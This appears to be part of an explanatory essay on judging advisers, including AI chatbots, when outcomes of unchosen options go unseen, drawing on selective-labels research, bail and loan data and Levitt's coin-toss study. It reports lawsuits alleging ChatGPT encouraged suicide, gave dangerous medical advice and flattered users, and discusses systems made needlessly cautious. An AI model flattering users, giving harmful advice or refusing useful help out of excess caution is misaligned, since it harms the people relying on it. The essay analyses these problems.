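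Her data cover 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. On average, companies in states with six-year commissioner terms were about 6 percentage points more likely to face a review in any year than those in states with five-year terms. The difference was about 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most, and zero for those whose costs had risen most. When states shortened their commissioners' terms, the share of companies facing a review dropped by about 20 points.

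These results fit Leaver's theory much better than the bribery one, but they are indirect. Commissioners with longer terms may open more reviews because they have more experience. Leaver acknowledges this, but replies that the sudden drop after terms were shortened counts against that explanation, since commissioners' experience wouldn't fall so quickly. The records also didn't consistently show whether the commission or the company had asked for a review. But companies usually want reviews to raise prices, and longer terms went with lower household bills.

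Leaver estimates that an extra year saved each household about $20 annually. This assumes that a household used about 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly three times the typical amount for an American home, so the actual saving was probably closer to $7.

If Leaver is right, one-sided publicity distorts the decisions of weak advisers most. A developer that knows its AI system is unreliable about medicines has more to gain from answers whose mistakes are hard to trace. Some extra caution from an unreliable system is sensible, but even Leaver's less able regulator is right 60% of the time, and the public would be better off if she followed her evidence.

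### Finding out who knows more

An evaluator who distrusts complaints could compare the adviser with a rival. Babichenko asks when this can work if an observer sees only the results of the decision-maker's choices. In his model, either the decision-maker or the rival adviser knows everything the other knows and something more. The observer wants to find out which one knows more, as voters might want to compare a government with an opposition whose policies nobody has tried.

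If both simply do their best, the record may not contain the answer. Suppose a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. Over 15 rounds, the observer sees this:

| Rounds | Decision-maker chooses | Adviser recommends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 2 each time |
| 5 | Safe | Risky | 2 each time |
| 5 | Risky | Risky | 3 four times, 1 once |

The comparison between the adviser and the decision-maker depends on the five rounds in which they disagreed. The risky option would have yielded an average of 2.6 in those rounds if the adviser knew more, or 1.8 if the decision-maker did. Babichenko shows that both cases can produce exactly this pattern, however many rounds the observer watches.

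The observer can learn more if the decision-maker and the adviser care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko studies tests that score each round from the choice, the recommendation and the visible result, then average the scores. If both parties choose at the same time, one such test always identifies the better-informed party in the long run. With two options, a round's score is the visible result if the parties chose the same option, and the negative of that result if they chose differently. The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or more; otherwise the adviser wins.

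For example, suppose that in each round one option pays 9 and the other pays 1, with each equally likely to be the good one. If only the adviser knows which is good, he names the bad one, and the decision-maker has to guess. Half the time she picks the good option, which differs from his advice, so the score is −9. The other half she picks the bad one, which matches his advice, so the score is +1. The average is −4, and the adviser wins. If only the decision-maker knows, she can pick the good option every time. The adviser's guess matches her choice half the time, so the scores of +9 and −9 average to 0, and a tie counts as a win for her.

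The test can also lead to very bad decisions. Suppose the adviser and the decision-maker both know that one option pays 9 and the other pays 1. If she always picked the better option, he would always name the other one, and she would lose. To protect herself, she has to pick the better option only 10% of the time. The expected score is then zero whichever option he names, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1. But her average result is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 9 if she always picked the better option.

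Other scoring tests do less damage, but Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better informed can guarantee more than half of the welfare that the decision-maker could have produced. She could get that much by tossing a coin. This limit applies to tests that treat every round alike. An observer could instead run the contest only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, and reward good results in the rest. Babichenko shows that this can identify the better informed almost every time, with no loss of welfare in the long run.

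### Who speaks first

The matching test fails if one party hears the other's choice before making their own. Even without knowing anything, an adviser who speaks second can always name the other option, and a decision-maker who chooses second can always copy the adviser. Babichenko proves that, in general, no scoring test can identify which party is better informed when they choose in turn.

There is an exception when one option is safe, with a known result, and the adviser speaks first. In the earlier example, the safe option pays 2 and the risky one pays 1 or 3. The observer ignores rounds in which the decision-maker plays safe. When she takes the risk, the observer can tell whether the adviser was right, because everyone knows what the safe option would have paid. The adviser gains a point if he recommended the option that turned out better and loses a point if he recommended the other.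 A better-informed adviser can avoid losing points on average, and he wins ties. A better-informed decision-maker can beat him by taking the risk only when she has reason to think he is wrong.

This test also rewards bad decisions. If the adviser recommends a risk that the decision-maker knows will probably fail, she has an incentive to take it anyway, so that everybody sees it fail. If he is right to recommend the risk, she has an incentive to play safe so that he gets no credit.

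When the decision-maker chooses first, no scoring test works, even if one of the options is safe. If she chooses the safe option, the adviser may know that she was wrong, but he can't prove it because nobody will see how the risky option would have turned out.

An AI system normally gives advice before the user decides, so the version in which the adviser speaks first is the closest match. In that version, the exception helps only if one option has a known result. Waiting for a cold to pass nearly meets this condition, but staying in a job does not, since Ines could not have known that her manager would give her a lot more work. When both options are uncertain, the general impossibility applies.

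Other assumptions carry over less well. Ines is not competing with the AI system, and she would be unlikely to resign to show that its advice was bad. Without that competition, the observer may be left with a record like the 15 rounds above, which fits both stories. She also makes this decision once, whereas the tests need many rounds. Finally, neither party knows everything the other knows, since the AI system may know more about accountancy jobs while Ines knows more about her manager.

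Two of Babichenko's assumptions would be fairly easy to change. The first is that the adviser only names an option, as in his main model. If both parties also had to forecast the result of whichever option was chosen, the observer could compare their errors. Suppose the AI system predicts that Ines will score 5 if she stays, and Ines predicts 7. She stays and scores 4, so the squared error is 1 for the system and 9 for Ines. Over many cases, the better-informed party would have the smaller average error. The second assumption is that one party knows everything the other knows. Without it, a system could be excellent at predicting how people fare when they stay but poor at predicting how they fare when they leave. From the people who stayed, the observer could check only the system's predictions about staying.

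The other assumption is that the same party always decides. If the two take turns, the observer can compare their results. Two AI systems can do this, though a user and an AI system can't easily. A developer that runs a new version alongside the old one without showing users its advice sees results only for the old version's advice. The developer can learn more by letting each version advise some users.

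### Lawsuits as a record of mistakes

Lawsuits are another visible record, and they are expensive. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Texas has brought a similar case, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

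The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that most of the states' examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and fed people's delusions. They also allege financial harm, including from poor tax advice.

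Most of these harms leave an event that somebody can investigate and a transcript that may help explain it, but needless caution rarely leaves either. If ChatGPT tells a woman to wait before seeing a doctor and she dies two days later, her family may find the conversation. If it persuades her not to start a tablet that would have prevented a stroke six years later, they probably won't connect the stroke to the advice. Similarly, the tax authorities will write to a man who claims too much, but he may never learn that he was entitled to a deduction the chatbot told him not to claim.

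The distinction here is whether people can trace a harm, which is separate from whether the adviser acted or failed to act. The states blame ChatGPT for failing to discourage suicide, an omission that appears in a transcript. Even a refusal could become evidence if someone begged for help and died within the hour.

The missing outcome also matters in lawsuits, because someone who seeks damages for bad advice usually has to show that she would have been better off without it. This can be straightforward if she swallowed a poison that a chatbot recommended. But Ines would have to show how her year at the other firm would have gone, and OpenAI's lawyers could point out that she might have lost that job in March.

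A developer that fears such lawsuits could pay doctors to find and correct dangerous medical answers, which would improve both the advice and the record. It could have the system tell everybody to ask a doctor, which would improve the record but leave people who can't get an appointment with no advice. Since the states' main charge concerns claims of safety, it could also tone down its advertising and leave the advice as it is. Nobody could tell from the number of lawsuits alone which of these it had done.

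Lawsuits can still correct errors that other feedback encourages. Users often give flattering answers a thumbs-up, but the attorneys general cite the flattery of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates people. A developer that worries about both lawsuits and ratings has less reason to let its models flatter users than one that looks only at ratings. But neither ratings nor lawsuits would do much to reveal that a polite, sensible-sounding recommendation to stay in a job was wrong.

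### Whether visible harms deserve more weight

One could reply that visible harms should count for more because they are worse. The lawsuits concern deaths and violence, while a user who gets an overcautious answer usually loses some time or misses out on something enjoyable. On this view, a developer that mostly reacts to lawsuits has its priorities roughly right.

This has a lot of merit, since an adviser that minimises harm should accept many small mistakes to avoid a grave one. The worst cases in the lawsuits may not even involve a difficult tradeoff, because a chatbot can stop encouraging suicide without giving worse advice about jobs or medicines.

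But the reply justifies giving weight to serious harm, whether or not anybody sees it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) helps distinguish the harm a mistake does from its consequences for the person who made it. The paper models a person, such as a doctor or a judge, who receives an algorithm's recommendation and then decides. A mistake does real harm, and if the person made it by going against the recommendation, they also face personal consequences, such as an audit or public blame.

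Take a doctor deciding whether to test a patient for a disease. Suppose a needless test does 1 unit of harm and missing the disease does 9. She should skip the test when the probability of disease is below

1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

Now suppose the algorithm recommends the test, and she would suffer blame worth another 10 units if she skipped it and the patient turned out to be ill. She will then skip it only when the probability is below

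1 / (1 + 9 + 10) = 5%

The 9 belongs in the calculation because it reflects how bad the disease is, whereas the 10 reflects only her own trouble. Because of the 10, she tests patients whose risk is between 5% and 10%, although testing them does more harm than good on average.

The same separation applies to a developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people ask an AI system about a medicine. Three die from side effects if it answers, and eight die from going without the medicine if it refuses. All eleven possible deaths are equally serious, so a difference in seriousness can't justify refusing. A developer would refuse only if it gave each death from side effects more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times the weight of a death from going without. As with the FDA, that extra weight could reflect a sincere moral view, or just the fact that only the families of people killed by side effects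 are likely to sue.

Uncertainty is a better reason to give the unseen deaths less weight. The developer can confirm each of the three deaths, but it can only estimate the eight, and the estimate may be wrong. If it thought the true number was equally likely to be eight or zero, it should count four. That is still more than three, while a developer that looked only at its legal record would count none of the unseen deaths.

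McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the recommendations themselves. If doctors are afraid to go against a recommendation to test, the algorithm should recommend testing less often. It can also withhold a recommendation in borderline cases, so that nobody can blame the doctor for ignoring one. This could also help evaluators, because when doctors almost never overrule an algorithm, very few patients' results can show what happens when they do.

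## Estimating unseen outcomes from past decisions

Courts, banks and hospitals keep records of millions of past decisions, and an evaluator can search them for outcomes that an adviser's own users never saw. If Ines stayed in her job, the evaluator can look at what happened to similar people who left. But those people may have left for reasons missing from the records. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in bail decisions, where the gap in the records is easy to describe.

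When a judge grants bail, the defendant goes home until his trial, and the court finds out whether he comes back. If she jails him instead, he can't miss his trial, and nobody learns whether he would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term selective labels for data like these, where a label is the outcome a model is supposed to predict.

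### Reasons missing from the records

Suppose a developer trains a model on released defendants to predict who will miss his trial. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability that a defendant with recorded features X will miss his trial, given that a judge chose to release him. The court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability among all defendants with those features.

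If the judge relies only on the recorded features, the defendants she releases miss their trials at the same rate as all defendants with those features would, but she usually sees more. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. For 50 of them, a relative has come to court and promised to drive the defendant to his trial, which the file doesn't mention. Of these 50, 10% would miss their trials if released, compared with 40% of the others. The judge releases the 50 with relatives, and five miss their trials. She jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed theirs. A model trained on the outcomes of the released defendants would predict that 10% of people with this file miss their trials, when the true rate is 25%. If the court then let the model decide and it released all 100, 25 would miss their trials instead of the predicted ten.

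Ordinary testing would not reveal the error. If the developer set aside the records of some released defendants for testing, the model would predict that 10% of them would miss their trials, and about 10% would. Ten times as many records would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines it in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Doctors decide whom to test further partly from information the models don't receive, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are not representative of all patients.

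### The best and worst cases

The most cautious method is to calculate the result twice, giving every missing outcome its worst possible value and then its best. Suppose 100 people consider leaving their jobs, 70 leave, and 49 of those 70 do well. If everyone had left, the number doing well would have been 49 if leaving went badly for all 30 who stayed, and 79 if it went well for all of them. The true number is between 49 and 79, whatever reasons people had for staying.

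The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind around 1990. They require almost no assumptions, but they are wide, and more data doesn't narrow them much. If a survey covered a million people and 30% of them stayed, the range would still be 30 percentage points.

Advice about jobs also has two sets of missing outcomes. Research on bail and lending usually deals with only one, because it sets the outcome of a refusal by convention, as D’Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025). Suppose 49 of the 70 people who left and 18 of the 30 who stayed did well. Had everyone left, between 49 and 79 would have done well, and had everyone stayed, between 18 and 88 would have. The effect of leaving is therefore between 49 − 88 = −39 and 79 − 18 = +61 percentage points. Without further assumptions, such a range is always 100 points wide and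 includes zero, so it cannot show which option is better on average.

Outside knowledge can greatly narrow the bounds. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% of them had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. From these figures alone, the share of all the women who had cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to over 50%. But according to published statistics it is about 2%, which implies about 1% among the women without a mammogram.

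To estimate individual women's risks, Balachandar and colleagues also assumed that some features affect whether a woman is tested only through her risk of disease. A patient's height, for example, might matter to her doctor only if it makes cancer more likely. The resulting estimates predicted diagnoses and were consistent with known risk factors. A careers adviser has no figure equivalent to the 2%, because nobody publishes the share of accountants who would be happier in other work.

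Bounds can sometimes show which of two algorithms is better even when the error rate of each is uncertain. Suppose a court uses an algorithm to predict which defendants will miss their trials, though judges don't always follow it. A rival algorithm disagrees with it about 40 defendants. The existing algorithm predicted that all 40 would miss their trials, and the rival predicts that none would. Judges released 30 of them, and 25 came back. In the worst case for the rival, all ten jailed defendants would have missed their trials. The existing algorithm would then be right about 15 people and the rival about 25, so the rival is better whatever the missing outcomes are. If judges had released only 20 of the 40 and 15 had come back, the worst case would favour the existing algorithm by 25 to 15, and we couldn't tell from the records which algorithm was better.

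*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) turns this reasoning into a general test for predictions with two possible outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether any rival algorithm could make fewer errors in each of two groups, such as racial groups, without treating the groups more unequally. They prove that an evaluator needs to check only the pattern in which the existing algorithm was right about every missing outcome. If a rival is still better under that pattern, their method constructs a single algorithm that is better under every possible pattern, and calculates how large an improvement it guarantees. The test requires some recorded examples of both outcomes for every type of case.

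### Weighting the recorded cases

To get a single figure instead of a range, an evaluator has to assume something about the people whose outcomes are missing. Inverse probability weighting assumes that they resemble people with the same recorded features whose outcomes are known. Each known case then stands in for several unknown ones:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / P(recorded | xᵢ)

The sum runs over the recorded cases. Here yᵢ is 1 if the counted event happened to person i and 0 otherwise, and P(recorded | xᵢ) is the probability that someone with features xᵢ has a recorded outcome. The correction for unequal reporting of break-up advice was a simple case of this formula, since 60 / 0.6 and 5 / 0.05 both give 100 mistakes.

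The same method can estimate how everyone would have fared after leaving a job. Suppose 200 people considered it, and those with savings were much more likely to go:

| People | Number | Left | Did well after leaving | Chance of leaving | Estimate if all had left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.8 | 60 / 0.8 = 75 |
| Without savings | 100 | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 8 / 0.2 = 40 |

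Of the 100 people who left, 68% did well. The weighted estimate is that 115 of the 200, or 57.5%, would have done well if everyone had left. This is lower than the 68% observed because people without savings were rare among the leavers and tended to do worse.

The formula works only if every type of person has some chance of a recorded outcome. Statisticians call this the overlap condition. Suppose an AI adviser never advises people without savings to leave, and everyone follows its advice. The probability in the formula is then zero for these people, and no outcomes are recorded for them. The developer can't use the adviser's past record to find out whether a new version that sometimes advised them to leave would do better. A very small probability is nearly as bad. If one person in 100 without savings had left, that person's result alone would decide whether the estimate for the whole group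 was 0 or 100.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because experts act most consistently on the cases they find easy. In New Hampshire, for instance, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. A court with such a rule has no records of how murder suspects behave after release, so without further assumptions, a model trained on its records can only extrapolate from people accused of other crimes.

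A refinement called doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts outcomes. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this method to test prediction models on data with selective labels. The evaluator predicts outcomes for everyone, then corrects the total using the errors in the recorded cases, weighted as before. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people with savings and 50% of those without would do well after leaving, or 120 of the 200. Among the 80 leavers with savings, it predicted 56 successes and there were 60, so the correction is 4 / 0.8 = +5. Among the 20 without savings, it predicted ten and there were eight, so the correction is −2 / 0.2 = −10. The final estimate is 120 + 5 − 10 = 115, the same as before, although both predictions were wrong.

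If the model had correctly predicted 75% and 40%, its errors among the leavers would have averaged zero, and the estimate would still have been 115 even if the evaluator had got the chances of leaving wrong. The method needs only the predictions or the chances of leaving to be right, which helps an evaluator who isn't sure about either.

Neither version corrects for reasons missing from the records. In the bail example, all 100 files were identical, so every released defendant would get the same weight and the estimate would still be 10%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, showed the same problem using 10,459 approved home loans with complete repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, randomly assigned each application to one, and hid the outcome whenever that officer refused the loan. The officers' decisions depended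 partly on a factor related to repayment that the models were not given. Models trained with inverse probability weights were about as accurate as models trained on the approved loans without correction.

If the records contain every reason that matters and overlap holds, unseen outcomes are much less of a problem. Liu and colleagues prove that under these conditions their comparison of accuracy and equal treatment has an exact answer, for any way of scoring errors. An evaluator can partly check overlap by counting cases, but can't tell from the records whether an important reason is missing. The assumption that none is missing needs support from somebody who knows how people made the decisions.

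### Strict and lenient judges

Courts offer a way around this problem because one judge may jail a defendant whom another would have released. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, strict and lenient judges see similar groups of defendants, even in characteristics that the case files don't record.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their trials. A model ranks those 90 by risk and selects the ten riskiest for jail. Six of these ten had missed their trials, so 80 released defendants and 12 missed trials remain. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 miss their trials. At the same release rate, the model's choices lead to three fewer missed trials.

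This comparison doesn't require guessing any outcomes, because the model only removes people from a group whose outcomes are all known. For the same reason, contraction can't evaluate a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. D'Amour ran into this limit as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. The repayment records could show whether an AI system was right to refuse someone a loan officer had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone the officer had refused.

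Contraction may also give the model credit for the lenient judge's decisions. She had already jailed ten people, perhaps because of how they behaved in court, and the comparison keeps them in jail. Suppose that the model, deciding alone, would jail 20 of the 100 defendants, made up of five of those ten and 15 of the people she released. If seven of those 15 had missed their trials, 11 missed trials would remain among people with known outcomes. The other five people she jailed, whom the model would release, could add up to five more. The total would therefore be between 11 and 16, which could be better or worse than the stricter judge's 15.

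Data from two groups of decision-makers can narrow such a range more than data from the more lenient group alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved this as part of their work on trials that randomise whether officials see AI recommendations, and D’Amour explains the idea with loans. Suppose an AI system would approve 60 of every 100 applicants. Applicants go at random to officers who follow either a strict set of rules or a lenient one, with these results among the applicants whom the system would approve:

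| Officers | Approved by the officers | Repaid | Defaulted | Possible defaults if all 60 got loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 38 | 2 | 2 to 22 |
| Lenient | 46 | 36 | 10 | 10 to 24 |
| Both together | – | at least 38 | at least 10 | 10 to 22 |

The strict officers found 38 people who would repay, so at most 22 of the 60 would default. The lenient officers found 10 who would default, so at least 10 would. Since the two groups of applicants are alike, both limits apply to each group, which puts the number of defaults between 10 and 22. That range is narrower than either set of officers gives alone. The evaluator can't add the two sets of approvals together, because nobody knows how many applicants both sets of officers would have approved.

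### From a range to a single figure

The same reasoning can bound the risk in the whole population of defendants. Under the lenient judge, 18 people missed their trials and ten were in jail, so between 18 and 28 would have missed them if she had released everybody. The stricter judge's results give a range of 15 to 35, which does not narrow this. But a third judge with poor judgment, who released 80 people and saw 21 miss their trials, would raise the lower limit to 21. Chen and colleagues prove that taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives the narrowest range that the records can support, if cases reach judges at random and nobody assumes anything further.

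In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, so her records would have almost no missing outcomes. Where no such judge exists, they estimate her results by extending the trend among real judges. In the example, the strict judge released 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released (18.75%) missed their trials. The lenient judge released 90 of 100, and 18 (20%) missed theirs. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 21.25%.

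One study applied this approach to bail in New York City, where judges released 73% of defendants on average. A machine-learning algorithm set to the same release rate recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested, even though it did not use race in its predictions. An evaluator who looked only at released defendants could have reached a different result, because judges may have used different standards in choosing which white and Black defendants to release.

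The trend might not continue in a straight line. If the last ten people the lenient judge jailed were clearly dangerous, the true figure could be close to 28. Arnold and colleagues can fit curves instead, but the further the judges' release rates fall below 100%, the more the estimate depends on the shape the evaluator chooses.

Another approach divides the extra missed trials by the extra releases. In the example, the lenient judge released ten more people than the strict one and had three more missed trials:

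(18 − 15) / (90 − 80) = 30%

This can't be the rate for all defendants, because 72 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants returned for trial, so at most 28 could have failed to return. The formula gives the rate for the extra ten people, which matches the rate for everybody only if those ten are typical. They aren't, presumably because the strict judge had good reasons to jail them.

Chen and colleagues worked out exactly when such a formula is valid. Roughly, facts missing from the records must not affect both a defendant's risk and how much his chance of release depends on the judge. This is true if the files contain everything that predicts the outcome, or if all judges respond to the missing facts in the same way, so that a more lenient judge raises the chance of release equally for everyone with the same file. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real cases.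 In their experiment with home loans, a method that used only the bounds was more accurate than one that used the exact formula, even when the condition was true. They suggest that the formula is unstable because it divides one estimate by another.

### When all the experts agree

Differences between judges can't be used to estimate outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. Their method first predicts what the experts will decide in each case. If the chance that their decision will allow an outcome to be recorded is below a small threshold, such as 5%, it treats their decision as correct. It uses recorded outcomes for the other cases, and can weight them to correct for those still missing.

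They tested the idea on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The records show whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, but only for calls that staff chose to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children. Adding the experts' agreement made little difference to the model's measured accuracy, apparently because staff confidently dismissed only a few types of call. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data in which staff were correct about every call they dismissed. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the experts' agreement fixed much of the problem.

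The experts in the artificial data were right by design, but real experts can all be wrong. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) later warned in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that experts may agree because they share mistakes or biases, and that the recorded data alone can't rule this out. Usually only one member of staff assesses each call, so their method also checks whether a prediction about staff decisions rests on the past decisions of many people or only a few. Otherwise, one employee's repeated decisions could be mistaken for a consensus.

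The hot stove effect makes shared mistakes more likely. If careers advisers all discourage freelancing, they may have good reason, or they may all have stopped recommending it after a few bad results and so seen no later results that could correct them. An evaluator who used the advisers' shared opinion to fill in the missing outcomes would be assuming the advice is right, which is what the evaluation is meant to test.

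Experts can instead estimate the missing outcome case by case. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers test a model's accuracy in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and compare its predictions for the others with experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are specific to the patient. But if doctors wrongly believe that a particular sign rules out recovery, they will withdraw treatment from patients who show it, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm the belief.

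### From bail to chatbots

A court knows what the judge decided, even when it doesn't know what would have followed from the alternative, but the developer of a chatbot often knows only what the system recommended. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether to leave their jobs and 100 of them answer a follow-up survey, which shows that 70 left and 49 of those did well. If all 1,000 had left, between 49 and 979 would have done well, because the outcome of leaving is unknown for the other 930. These bounds are valid, but they are so wide that they give the developer almost no information.

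Weighting could narrow this to a single estimate if the developer could list everything that affected who left, who replied to the survey and how things turned out. That list is much harder to make for Ines than for a loan applicant, because a loan officer knows little about an applicant beyond her file and an interview, whereas Ines has spent years with her manager. She may have a private reason to expect a better year elsewhere, and that reason would affect both her decision and its result. A long conversation with an AI system probably contains more of these reasons than a court file does, but people still leave out what embarrasses them or seems too obvious to mention.

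Bail is also a choice between two clearly defined options, but an AI system might tell Ines to stay until she has an offer, ask for fewer hours and see a doctor about her sleep. Almost nobody else will receive exactly that advice, so the overlap condition fails unless the evaluator groups similar answers. Grouping everything as "stay" or "leave" provides enough cases, but it mixes good versions of each recommendation with poor ones. The methods for bail and loans also assume that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on how somebody reached it. That is plausible for a loan, but somebody who leaves a job after two weeks of planning with an AI system may do better than somebody who resigns during an argument.

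An adviser can also make past records out of date by changing the people it advises. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that change the population they make predictions about, when outcomes are seen only for the people the models accept. If a popular chatbot began telling people to save six months' pay before resigning, people who resigned later would have more savings than those who resigned earlier, so the old records would be a poor guide to how the later group fared.

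One chatbot might recommend leaving more often than another, just as one judge might release more defendants than another. But people choose their chatbot rather than being assigned one at random, and those who choose differently may have different lives. Comparing people who ask the same chatbot just before and just after an update reduces this problem, because the two groups are probably similar. However, methods that compare judges work only if the judge affects the outcome solely through the decision to release or jail. An update usually changes a chatbot's tone and reasoning as well as its recommendations, and those changes could affect how a user's year goes whether she stays or leaves.

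Chatbots have a source of random variation that few courts have. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who type the same question may get different recommendations for reasons unrelated to their lives. A developer can run a question many times to estimate how often each recommendation comes up. If the system recommends staying 70 times in 100 and leaving 30 times, and somebody collects people's later results, the developer can compare the two groups using weights of 1 / 0.7 and 1 / 0.3. This would show the effect of receiving one answer rather than the other, whether or not people followed it. If the system recommends staying all 100 times, there is no second group to compare, so the advice it gives most consistently is the hardest to check.

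## Randomising advice and following people up

An evaluator can randomly assign recommendations to users and then ask everyone how things went, instead of relying on accidental variation in a chatbot's answers and waiting for complaints. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, and complete follow-up keeps the more conspicuous mistakes from being overrepresented. Using only one of these methods can produce a less accurate estimate than using neither.

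Suppose 1,000 people are wondering whether to leave their jobs, and 500 of them have a good offer elsewhere. Staying would go badly for half of each group. Leaving would go badly for 20% of those with an offer and 80% of those without, so the average risk is 50% for both choices. Of the people who leave and do badly, 20% complain to their adviser, compared with 4% of those who stay and do badly.

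| Who leaves | Bad outcomes after leaving | Bad outcomes after staying | Complaints about leaving | Complaints about staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an offer | 100 | 250 | 20 | 10 |
| 500 people chosen by chance | 250 | 250 | 50 | 10 |

When people choose for themselves, complaints make leaving look twice as risky as staying, while a survey of everyone makes it look much safer. If people are assigned at random but the adviser still relies on complaints, leaving looks five times as risky. Only random assignment combined with a full survey correctly shows that the risks are equal, at 250 against 250. This result is an average across people with and without offers, so it doesn't describe either group, and it doesn't show how any one person would have fared with the other choice.

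### A coin toss about leaving

Researchers can't order people to resign or divorce. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) instead recruited people who couldn't make up their minds and asked them to let a coin decide. His website, which he launched in January 2013 and advertised largely through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, offered questions such as "Should I quit my job?" Visitors described their situation and said how likely they were to make the change. They could also name a friend or relative who would answer surveys. The site tossed a virtual coin. In most cases, heads meant they should make the change within two months, and tails meant they should leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed the participants and the people they had named after two months and again after six. His data cover 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about leaving a job and 1,686 about ending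 a relationship.

A coin toss gives advice that isn't based on any information about the person. Since heads and tails go to similar people, the results can show whether undecided people do better by changing or by staying put. Undecided people are also the ones advice is most likely to sway. Levitt points out that forcing 500 randomly chosen couples to divorce would reveal the average effect of divorce, which is of little use to someone whose marriage is already close to divorce.

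Ten of the questions were ones that outside raters considered important, such as whether to leave a job, end a relationship or have a child. On these, heads raised the share of people who made the change by about 11 percentage points. Levitt's estimates imply that after six months the people who got heads were also about 0.24 points happier, on a ten-point scale. If the coin affected happiness only by changing decisions, the whole gain belongs to the 11% whose decisions it changed, and the effect of following is

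0.241 / 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points

The table gives the six-month results for all ten questions together and for four of them separately. The 95% ranges follow from Levitt's standard errors.

| Question | Extra people who changed after heads | Happiness of people who changed, compared with people who didn't | Estimated effect of changing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11.2% | +1.0 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
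| Leaving a job | 7.0% | +1.9 | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Ending a relationship | 15.7% | +0.3 | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Going back to school | 13.3% | +0.9 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Having a child | 19.3% | +0.4 | −0.5 | −3.0 to 2.1 |

The figure for leaving a job is too imprecise to take literally, because its range extends beyond the nine points that separate the ends of a 1-to-10 scale. It is imprecise because the coin changed so few people's decisions. When only 7% change their decision, a trial needs about 1 / 0.07², or 200, times as many participants to reach a given precision as it would if everyone followed the coin. It is more credible that leaving helped these people on average than that it helped them by five points.

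In standard economic theory, people who can't choose between two options should do about equally well with either. Levitt concludes that people facing big decisions may be too cautious. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), he made this a general rule: anyone who can't decide should "choose the action that represents a change". The rule goes further than his evidence. His estimates for going back to school and having a child don't support it, and he found no clear effect on happiness for less important questions, such as whether to go on a diet. His participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and they liked the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin.

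In his two-month survey, making an important change had no clear effect on happiness, yet it raised people's belief that they had decided correctly by 0.46 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right). Across all the questions, this hindsight rating had a correlation of only 0.10 with happiness four months later. A developer who asked users after two months whether they had made the right decision would therefore have learned very little about who would be happy later.

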